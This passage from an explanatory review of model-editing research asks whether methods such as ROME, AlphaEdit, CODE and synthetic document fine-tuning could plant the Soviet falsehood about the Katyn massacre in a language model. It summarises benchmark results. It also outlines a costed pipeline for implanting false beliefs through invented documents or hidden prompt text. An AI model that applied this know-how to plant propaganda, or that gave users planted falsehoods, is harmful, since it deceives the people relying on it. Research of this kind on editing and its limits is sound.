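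The ranges below cover all nine methods on Llama 3 8B. A high figure in the middle column is bad, because the model is giving the new answer where it should not.

| Test set | New answer to the editing prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | Calls the new fact "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 46–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 60–71% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 16–34% |
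| WikiCounterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 46–66% |

On three of the four test sets, adding "not" to the prompt made surprisingly little difference to how often the edited models gave the new answer. On the fourth, WikiCounterfact, they rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on every test set is too strong for that set.

Negation also made little difference when Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Asked afterwards for the fact in question, such as Darrieux's mother language, the model gave the negated answer ("English") in 76% to 86% of the CounterFact cases. Someone who tried to protect a model by inserting "The Katyn massacre was not carried out by the German army" might therefore teach it the Soviet claim that the German army was responsible.

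Liu and colleagues think this happens because an edit ties the subject directly to the new object, so the words between them have little effect. They compare it to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which a little noise makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon without making the picture look any more like a gibbon. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because unedited models may also have trouble with "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) separately measures how often a model repeats its original answer when the question is negated. To know how much of the failure comes from editing, we would need to know how often the same models repeat their true, unedited answers to negated questions, which Liu and colleagues' tables don't show.

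The true/false results are harder to dismiss, because the statement contains no negation. They are also worse on Qwen2.5 7B. On CounterFact, its edited versions called the new fact true in only 27% to 37% of cases, though they produced it in 65% to 94% when completing the sentence. After such an edit, a model could complete "The Katyn massacre was carried out by" with "the German army" but reject the claim when asked directly.

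Suppose a model has been edited to repeat the Soviet claim that the German army carried out the Katyn massacre. If it also completes "The Katyn massacre was not carried out by" with "the German army", the resulting sentence is true. The edit would have failed, because the model would be giving both the Soviet version and its denial, depending on whether the prompt contains "not".

### Prompts that mention the true answer

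People who ask about Katyn often know who did it, so the NKVD is likely to come up in the conversation. Xie and colleagues studied what happens when the true answer appears shortly before the question. They use the term "superficial editing" for an edit that works on the plain prompt but gives way to the original answer when they add text in front of it. They tried three kinds of added text:

- a Wikipedia summary of the true answer, up to three sentences long (for Katyn, the opening of the article on the NKVD)
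- the true answer repeated several times ("NKVD NKVD NKVD")
- a question that contains the true fact ("Did the NKVD carry out the Katyn massacre?")

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B went back to the original answer after CounterFact edits. By the older measure, all three methods had succeeded in every case on the plain prompts.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
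| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These failure rates apply to edits already known to be fragile, not to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the cases in which the original answer had come back. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select these cases, but it still did worst with two of the three kinds of text. MEMIT's edits failed in 66% to 79% of cases on Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 31% to 37% on the smaller 7B version, although the two models' test sets may not be equally hard.

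Xie and colleagues also traced where the old answer comes from. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer without bringing back the old one. The old answer returned in later layers, where certain attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism) copied information about it to the position where the model produces its next word. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward matrices in earlier layers and leave those heads unchanged.

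A user can also express doubt. Scialanga and colleagues tested two such prompts on 150 edits from CounterFact. One questions the new answer, somewhat repetitively, and the other explicitly suggests that the old answer is correct. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) repeated the tests on 120 edits. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B kept the new answer. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from Scialanga and colleagues.

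| Method | Doubt about the new answer | Old answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1%, 3% | 23%, 41% |
| MEMIT | 12% | 54% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 0%, 0% | 4%, 5% |
| SAKE | 92%, 92% | 99%, 96% |
| MEGA | 100% | 97% |

ROME's edits barely survived the first kind of doubt, partly because the prompt expressing it was repetitive, which often leads models to repeat its wording. New facts held up even less well when they were put in the prompt instead of edited into the model. A hidden instruction to give the Soviet version of Katyn might therefore fail as soon as a user objected, although newer models are much better than Llama 2 at sticking to an operator's instructions.

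An edit is even less likely to hold when the prompt includes a passage supporting the old answer. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and then had the model choose between its old answer and the new one. A model edited with UltraEdit wrote the new answer 58.5% of the time when answering freely but chose it only 37.3% of the time, close to the unedited model's 33.7%. A model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, but this fell to 5.9% when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, below the unedited model's 14.0%.

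Even poor passages had this effect. The unedited model had written them from memory, and one described the asteroid 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. An encyclopedia article on Katyn would presumably have a stronger effect. When the passage supported the new answer instead, the AlphaEdit model chose that answer 93.5% of the time, so a user who pasted in the Burdenko report would tend to get the Soviet version in reply.

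Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts repeatedly. After first correcting the model's answers, they replaced the correct answers with false ones, and the AlphaEdit model chose the false answer 56.6% of the time. They then edited the correct answers back in, but the model chose them only 56.8% of the time, well short of the original 79.4%. Anyone who finds a planted falsehood would do better to restore a clean copy of the model than to reverse the edit.

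### Methods that hold up better

SAKE, a method proposed by Scialanga and colleagues, does well when prompts express doubt about the new answer, partly because it starts from many wordings of a fact. A language model writes about 100 versions of the sentence. SAKE records the original model's internal activations on each version, with and without an added instruction that makes the model give the new answer. It then computes a transformation from the activations without the instruction to those with it. When a later question resembles the recorded versions closely enough, SAKE applies the transformation in the last layer. Cao and colleagues' MEGA does something similar in the middle and later layers, where they found that successful edits promote the new answer most. On reworded CounterFact prompts, MEGA scored 91% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 81% for ROME.

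Neither method changes the weights. Like add-on memories, both suit someone who runs a chat service better than someone who uploads a doctored model.

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does change the weights. It first fine-tunes selected feed-forward layers on the new fact, using reasoning that the model wrote itself, with the final answer replaced by the new one. It then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete responses to each question, and training favours those that score highest, mainly for reaching the new answer. This second stage addresses the weakness that teacher forcing had hidden, because the model now trains on text it generated itself.

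After 1,000 edits with EtCon, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 75.1% of QAEdit's editing questions and 63.0% of the rewordings when it answered in free-form text. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored close to zero. EtCon's second stage also helps other methods. Adding it to AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B raised success on reworded ZsRE questions from 14.0% to 38.7%. It did almost nothing when applied to an unedited model, so the edit has to come first.

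EtCon was less successful at replacing true facts with false ones. On CounterFact, it scored 59.6% on the editing questions and 43.2% on the rewordings. These scores are impressive after 1,000 edits, but no better than ROME's with one edit at a time.

Almost all of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer that answer without writing out their reasoning. Many current models reason in writing first, which gives them another chance to recall the true answer. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit to a model that reasons about pictures. The edit passed the teacher-forced test, but when the model reasoned freely, it correctly identified the building in the photograph, explicitly rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer. *CRANE* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the written reasoning relies on the new fact. A model reasoning about Katyn would have far more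 information to draw on than one photograph.

### The missing experiment on real history

No published experiment appears to have planted a real state-sponsored falsehood with a localized edit and then tested whether it survives rewording. CounterFact consists of simple facts about people, places and products, and Chen and colleagues' claims concern science and everyday life. Ortu and colleagues use documented historical revisionism, but they change only the prompts, not the models.

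It is hard to guess how Katyn would compare. Books and articles link the NKVD to the massacre in many different sentences, so a model can reach the true answer in many ways that an edit to one sentence might miss. But the training text also contains the Soviet version, including a culprit, a date and a military unit.

Such an experiment would also need a different way of scoring. Ortu and colleagues found that, under neutral prompts, their models invented history in only 0.8% to 4.2% of responses, depending on the model. More often, responses that departed from the factual account left out or softened what happened, or presented two versions as equally credible. An edited model might likewise say only that Germany and the Soviet Union each blamed the other for Katyn. The standard tests would count this as a failed edit because the model never named the German army as the killers, but the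 answer could still serve a government that wanted to cast doubt on Soviet guilt.

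## Whether related facts change with it

An edit that holds however the question is worded still changes only one subject-relation-object triple. If the German army had carried out the Katyn massacre, much of the surrounding history would also have to be different. A model trained on ordinary books and web pages will have most of that history stored.

| Question | Documented answer | Answer the false claim needs |
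|---|---|---|
| When did the Katyn massacre happen? | Spring 1940 | After German troops reached Smolensk in July 1941 |
| Who held Smolensk in spring 1940? | The Soviet Union | The same, but only if the date of the massacre moves |
| What did the Politburo order on 5 March 1940? | The shooting of the prisoners | Something else |
| Why did the Nuremberg judgment not mention Katyn? | The Soviet case against the Germans was weak | Unclear |
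| What did Moscow admit in April 1990? | The NKVD's responsibility | A crime the NKVD had not committed |
| Which state did victims' relatives take to the European Court of Human Rights? | Russia | Germany, or none |
| Whose victims does the Katyn memorial commemorate? | The NKVD's | The German army's |

Questions about Smolensk, the Politburo or the 1990 admission need not name the Katyn massacre, the subject of the edit, so a single edit should not change the model's answers to them. Questions about Nuremberg, the European court or the memorial may mention Katyn in passing, and the edit could affect those answers slightly or not at all. The question about the massacre's date shares the edit's key, so its answer may well change, but the edit is not calculated to change it to autumn 1941.

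Researchers measure ripple effects in four main forms:

- A reversed question starts from the object. After the edit, "Which massacre of Polish officers did the German army carry out?" should lead to Katyn.
- A multi-hop question needs two or more facts in a row. "Who headed the organisation that carried out the Katyn massacre?" has the answer Beria. The edited answer would be Walther von Brauchitsch, the German army's commander-in-chief in autumn 1941.
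- A logical implication must hold if the new fact does. German soldiers cannot have shot prisoners near Smolensk before Germany invaded.
- A time-stamped fact is true for a stated period. "Whom did Moscow officially blame for Katyn?" has one answer for 1985 and another for 1995.

### Reversed questions

Localized edits fail almost completely on reversed questions. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested edits such as making Paris the capital of England by asking for the capital of England. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts when asked in the direction of the edit, but only 0.88% when asked in reverse. Most methods did not make the desired reverse answer more probable. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better, with 51.78% recalled in reverse.

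Diffusion language models have the same problem even though they fill in missing words in any order, which suggests that the left-to-right order in which other models read is not the cause. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to mismatched keys, the same reason an edit can fail to change answers to questions that never name Katyn. It proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement.

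This means that a model edited to say the German army carried out the Katyn massacre should still bring up Katyn when asked which Polish prisoners the NKVD shot near Smolensk.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Two test sets from 2023 showed that editing one fact rarely changes related facts as it should. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built one of them, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It contains 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They used hand-written rules to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, they use one rule to infer who that person's mother must now be.

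The scores cover only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy on related facts. LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher when the prompt stated the new fact after "Imagine that" than when the model was edited with ROME.

After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical implications right for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject. Katyn is surely closer to the popular group.

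RippleEdits also checks facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. GPT-2 XL kept only 37.6% of them after ROME edits. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, across all question types, and found that the model had kept the original answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave no real answer ("unknown", "a mystery"), and in the rest it named something wrong or went off topic. A Katyn edit could therefore stop the model from giving its original date for the massacre without making it answer 1941.

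*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. It contains 9,218 chains of two to four facts with false edits, and 1,868 with real changes such as a new prime minister. In one chain, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing. The model must then say where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Each question has three wordings, and the model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

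GPT-J edited with ROME recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly. Prompting the edited model to write out its steps raised the score to 19.9%.

*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in the standard subset of 3,000 chains, edits from other chains made 998 answers wrong. This affects tests that apply all the edits together, but not ROME's 7.4%, which came from testing one chain at a time. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in 2024.

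Much of the failure probably occurs because the edit is held in a single layer. To answer who was responsible for the massacre that a certain memorial commemorates, the model must first identify the massacre as Katyn, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests such questions separately from those in which the edited fact comes first, and tries repeating the edit in several layers.

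### Multi-step reasoning from a malicious edit

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the MQuAKE test to study malicious editing. The multi-hop columns below give the share of questions to which the model gave the answer implied by the false fact. IKE is a form of in-context editing that adds worked examples.

| Model | Method | Recalled the false fact | Multi-hop, before | Multi-hop, after |
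|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 100% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | IKE | 55.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 86.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B | IKE | 58.3% | 17.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 98.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IKE | 66.2% | 16.7% | 46.5% |

In Mao and colleagues' tests, ROME edits nearly always planted the lie, but the lie's consequences appeared in only two to five more answers per hundred. With MEMIT, the increase was about one per hundred. The ROME figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that malicious edits reliably corrupt a model's reasoning. The remaining answers weren't necessarily true, since the score doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a different mistake.

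More capable models reasoned much better from the false facts. With PokeMQA, a method that splits a question into steps and supplies the false facts as needed, GPT-4 gave the implied answer 69.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 70.1%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 46.0% when all the test set's false facts were active at once. These results are worrying for anyone who relies on a model's intelligence to reject falsehoods, but Mao and colleagues did not edit either model's weights, so the results show what an operator could do with a prompt.

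Mao and colleagues also found that edits reflecting real changes in the world affected related facts more than invented ones did. After being edited with ROME, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 45.6% of multi-hop questions about real changes, against 21.0% for false facts. They attribute the difference to plausibility. That would matter for Katyn, because German forces did commit many massacres in the Soviet Union, which makes it plausible to blame them for this one. But about three quarters of the questions about real changes had only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts, so the gap may largely reflect easier questions.

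### Making the story consistent

A forger could try to repair the contradictions by editing each related fact too, but an early study suggests that this would work poorly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, made pairs of logically connected edits. In one pair, *Hamlet* changes from an English work to a French one, and then Shakespeare's language changes from French to German. The model should then conclude that *Hamlet* is in German. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model ranked the new conclusion above the outdated answer in only 29% of cases. The edits also cut the probability of the fact connecting each pair (here, that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*) by 81% on average. Editing the Katyn story one fact at a time might similarly damage the model's knowledge of how those facts are connected.

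Giving the model an explanation for the change works better. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied edited models that state a new fact and then take it back. A version of Llama 3.1 8B edited with AlphaEdit said that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and then, in the same answer, that it was in Paris. These contradictions nearly disappeared when the prompt included a short story explaining the change, in which a diplomatic agreement led to the tower being moved to Rome.

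Their method, CODE, trains the story into the model's weights. A copy of the original model is given the story and acts as a teacher. The editor first trains the edited model on the teacher's best reasoning, without including the story in the edited model's input. The edited model then generates its own answers, and further training brings its word probabilities closer to the teacher's. The table gives results on false facts.

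| Model | Method | Two-hop questions | Four-hop questions | Took back the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 10.3% | 3.5% | 24–41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 5.0% | 29–38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODE | 67.0% | 61.0% | 7–12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 31.3% | 18.5% | 27–34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 31.3% | 13.5% | 31–45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CODE | 75.3% | 75.5% | 4–6% |

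When asked why the new fact was true, Qwen2.5 7B reproduced the intended explanation for 83% to 87% of successful edits. An edit took about nine and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card, which is far longer than ROME takes but still practical. The paper warns that someone could use the method to plant convincing propaganda.

The Burdenko report already supplies a false story, in which the Polish prisoners were building roads west of Smolensk when the Germans captured them. But Katyn is harder to edit than the location of the Eiffel Tower. The story about the tower explains how a fact stopped being true, so the old facts about Paris can remain as history. A false story about Katyn has to deny that the true account was ever right and explain why Moscow itself confirmed that account in 1990. CODE's tests did not include stories of this kind.

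### Facts that change with time

An accurate edit can also make a model answer wrongly about what was true earlier. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a test set called AToKe from 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive holders of an office. They updated GPT-J from one fact to the next, then asked it dated questions about both periods. With ROME, the model correctly answered 99.99% of the questions about the new fact but only 2.41% of those about the earlier one, which it had known before the edit. After several updates to the same subject, the score for earlier facts was 0.26%.

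Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, traced the cause in Llama 3 8B. The early layers look up the subject in nearly the same way whatever date the question gives, and the date affects the answer only later. If k₁ and k₂ are the keys for two dates and ΔW is the edit, then

‖ΔWk₁ − ΔWk₂‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖

so nearly identical keys must receive nearly identical changes. Huang and colleagues treat the right-hand side as zero, which is a little generous. They measured a cosine of at least 0.97 between the subject's hidden states for the two dates, and two vectors of length one with that cosine still differ by about 0.24. But the AToKe scores suggest that ROME makes little use of the difference.

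Some methods partly solve this problem. Yin and colleagues edited the old and new facts together, with their dates, and raised ROME's score on earlier facts to 20%. PRISM Edit searches for a single value that yields either the old or the new answer, depending on the date that later layers add. It improved consistency across dates by 23.3 points over the best previous method on Llama 3. Keeping facts outside the original weights is not enough by itself. WISE does this, but *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes it collapsing several dated facts into one answer. The external memory in *Engram Injection* (2026) does better because it stores dates. It produced the new fact in 96% to 100% of cases and still preferred the old answer for earlier dates 99% of the time.

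Suppose the Russian government formally returned to blaming Germany for Katyn, and a developer updated a model to report that position. The update would be true, but with a method like ROME, the model might then say that Moscow also blamed Germany in 1995. A routine correction would have removed part of the record of the Soviet admission, although the model might still mention the admission when asked about Gorbachev.

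### Which other facts should change?

Tests of ripple effects need to specify how related facts should change, and for many edits the correct changes aren't obvious. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect this to belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs on learning something new. Suppose a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. The report doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian or both are from a third country.

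The Katyn edit is just as incomplete. If Germans shot the prisoners, they might have done it in 1941, or German troops might have been near Smolensk in 1940, or the NKVD might have handed the prisoners over to them. One classical theory is to give up whichever beliefs explain least. That favours moving the date, as the Burdenko Commission did, because the invasion of June 1941 explains much else about the war. But the Politburo's order and the KGB's 1959 note support the 1940 date, so moving it would mean rejecting them too, and it is unclear whether to call them forgeries or mistakes.

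An edit also gives the model no source for the new claim. A well-informed historian who heard the Soviet claim from a stranger would rationally reject it and keep all their other beliefs, but a model that did the same would fail the standard tests. Hase and colleagues point out that these tests leave it unclear whether a model should accept every edit or resist false ones.

The researchers trained a small model from scratch on machine-written sentences about an invented world, so that the test questions would have definite answers. In that world, a person's place of study makes certain occupations more likely. A separate statistical model calculated how much each belief should change after an edit. The language model always learned the edited fact, but when the most likely answer to a related question should have changed, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. The model had just 83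 million weights, and a larger one might do better, but the experiment shows that edits can fail to spread to related facts even when the correct consequences are not in dispute.

### Would a user notice?

Contradictions between an edited fact and related facts give a persistent questioner a good chance of finding the truth. If a model says that the German army carried out the Katyn massacre, a user who then asks what Moscow admitted in 1990 will probably get the true account. Longer answers also help, because they include dates and names that the edit did not change. When Li and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.1 both the old and new answers and asked it to describe the subject before choosing, it gave the old answer much more often than when they asked directly. Auditors can also look for such contradictions.

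But many people ask one question and read one short answer. On direct questions, the five editing methods in that comparison led Llama 3.1 to contradict itself in only 4% to 29% of replies. The model would not seem broken in other ways either. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% on general yes-or-no questions before ROME planted falsehoods and 61.1% afterward.

None of these studies tested human readers, so how often people would notice a contradiction is a matter of judgement. Most would probably miss one about Katyn. "The German army shot the prisoners in spring 1940" seems plausible to anyone who does not remember when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A reader who does remember will see that something is wrong, but may conclude that the date is wrong rather than the killers' identity, which agrees with the Soviet version.

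## Implanting a false event by training on invented documents

CODE trains a model on a story that explains one false fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead continues a model's training on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a false claim as true. Safety researchers use it to study how models behave when they hold false beliefs, such as that they are not being tested. The same procedure could teach a model a false account of a massacre through invented newspaper reports and textbook chapters.

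### Writing a false past

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences. For Katyn, the description could date the shootings to autumn 1941, name the German unit and explain why Moscow accepted the blame in 1990. The forger can therefore work out in advance many of the related changes that a localized edit does not make.

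The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and plans individual documents of each kind.
2. It writes about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the top of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
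4. They train the target model to predict the next token of this mixture, much as in its original training.

The variety of the training documents affects how a model uses the false claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. When every document was a paraphrase of the original description, the models repeated the claim just as readily if asked about it directly, but used it much less in answers to indirect questions.

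The invented documents don't have to look authentic. Consistency with the description helped a lot, but realistic style mattered little, and it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of each document warning that it was false weakened only the most absurd claims. By comparison, Soviet officers who had to deceive people spent three months preparing the graves at Katyn.

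### How it differs from a localized edit

ROME adds one column multiplied by one row to a single matrix. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a somewhat larger product to each matrix it adjusts:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the update has rank 64 at most. LoRA usually adjusts several matrices in every layer, so the change is spread across all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in these tests.

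What the model trains on seems to matter more than how large or broad the weight update is. Slocum and colleagues also tried rank-one updates, the same rank as ROME's. These did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted claims strongly after ten.

The 40,000 documents for one claim come to about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, two small commercial models, and training costs extra. Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training on documents is far slower than making a localized edit, but a government could easily afford it.

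Implanting a false event doesn't always require access to the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using invented conversations because the service did not accept plain documents. A ministry could use the same method to offer the public a doctored chatbot built on a well-known model, though this would not change the version that everyone else uses.

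### Belief depth

To judge the results, Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

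They tested 24 claims in four classes. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication, and the physical wall dates from late 1989 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
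| After the cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited them all into the model. Document training followed the steps above.

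The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaEdit, which is designed for facts with a short subject and a short object. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing context makes the key less distinct. The Soviet version of Katyn is easier to split into subject-relation-object triples. Even so, making many more edits per claim did not consistently improve the results.

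### Using the claim in other work

The generality tests used tasks related to a false claim without asking for the claim itself. For one egregious claim, that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions) of a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the false temperature should raise the estimate.

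Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, except with egregious claims, and AlphaEdit did poorly. One implanted claim was that a 2018 study had found traders unconsciously drawn to certain mathematical ratios. Asked how much tuition American universities earn from courses combining psychology and finance, the document-trained model cited the invented research as a reason for the courses' growth, while the AlphaEdit model never mentioned it.

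Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. An English-language forgery about Katyn could therefore reach Russian speakers through the model.

These scores come from another language model, which classified each answer as fitting either the true world or the false one. The researchers dropped answers that were too ambiguous. Ortu and colleagues found that distorted history often takes the form of omission or false balance, which a two-way classification can miss.

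*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a weaker effect from training models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions had broader effects. The documents' weaker effect is compatible with the stronger result above, which concerned facts rather than attitudes. A model might reliably date Katyn to 1941 but otherwise discuss the Soviet Union as before, which would do little for a government hoping to improve the country's reputation.

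### Arguing with the model

False beliefs implanted by document training are more robust than those implanted by prompting. Slocum and colleagues told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. In the Kansas case, where voters had rejected the amendment, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result. The document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

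Document-trained models also usually failed to find the error when asked to criticize a passage containing it, unless the claim was egregious. In a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions in the false story. The document-trained models mostly defended the story with details from the invented documents, while prompted models often conceded. However, the opponent in the published Kansas debate mainly questioned how a vote that narrow could have had such large effects. It didn't cite the real result, though a well-informed user would.

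The document-trained models gave far fewer false answers when a simulated web search returned a full true account, which worked better than arguing with them. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as much, so the implanted claims were no easier to dislodge this way than real knowledge. A doctored model would probably give many users the true account of Katyn if it were connected to a search engine that returned accurate results, but not if it ran offline.

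In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine this robustness with the convenience of a prompt. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in a special field before the text. They then put new facts in that field and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

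The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably improved the results. Under repeated objections, the model was still less likely to maintain the facts than models trained separately on each one, and it continued to do poorly on egregious facts. But the approach would let someone running a chat service rewrite an event by adding a line of hidden text instead of running a training job.

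In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, training separately on each fact made models worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. A forger who implanted a false massacre this way might also make the model less reliable about what exists.

### When the model reasons first

Slocum and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on six of the false claims, then made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the false answers. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose the false temperature, 450°F.

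Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, found that reasoning can undo an edit in the same model. Like CODE, their method trains a student model to match a teacher that has a background story in its prompt. Answering each question requires the new fact as an intermediate step. For example, if the new fact is that McDonald's has a new, fictional chief executive, a question might ask for the slogan of the company he leads.

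The table shows how often Qwen3-32B gave the new answer when it reasoned in writing. The realistic updates are changes such as a new chief executive, and the counterfactual ones contradict known facts.

| Method | Realistic: new fact | Realistic: multi-hop | Counterfactual: new fact | Counterfactual: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5.3% | 0.9% | 24.7% | 7.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 3.6% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
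| Stories, training on answers only | 98.2% | 94.4% | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Stories, training on reasoning too | 100% | 89.8% | 97.9% | 83.0% |

After editing with AlphaEdit, recall of the realistic updates was 96.5% without written reasoning but 17.5% with it. This suggests that a localized edit is an unreliable way to plant a falsehood in a modern model.

When the story method trained the model on answers alone, it also worked less well for implausible facts. In one case the model recalled a false marriage, called it "fictional" while reasoning and went back to the truth. Training on the teacher's reasoning largely prevented this. Bare facts worked worse than stories, partly because the teacher's reasoning then included remarks about having to accept a claim that conflicted with the real world. The student learned from these remarks to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

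It isn't clear why Slocum and colleagues saw so little of this reversion. It may be because they used far more text, or because many of Gao and colleagues' counterfactuals are absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. Nobody has run the two methods on the same facts.

### Truth probes

The third part of belief depth concerns the model's activations, and the usual tool is a linear probe. Let h be the hidden state at the end of a statement. The probe calculates

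p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers choose w and b so that p is high for statements known to be true and low for false ones.

Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real-world entities, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant, then applied it to the implanted claims. An edit passed only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Both document training and prompting passed for most claims outside the egregious class. Since prompted models readily abandon their claims, passing this test is weak evidence of belief. It may show only that the activations reflect whatever the model is currently treating as true.

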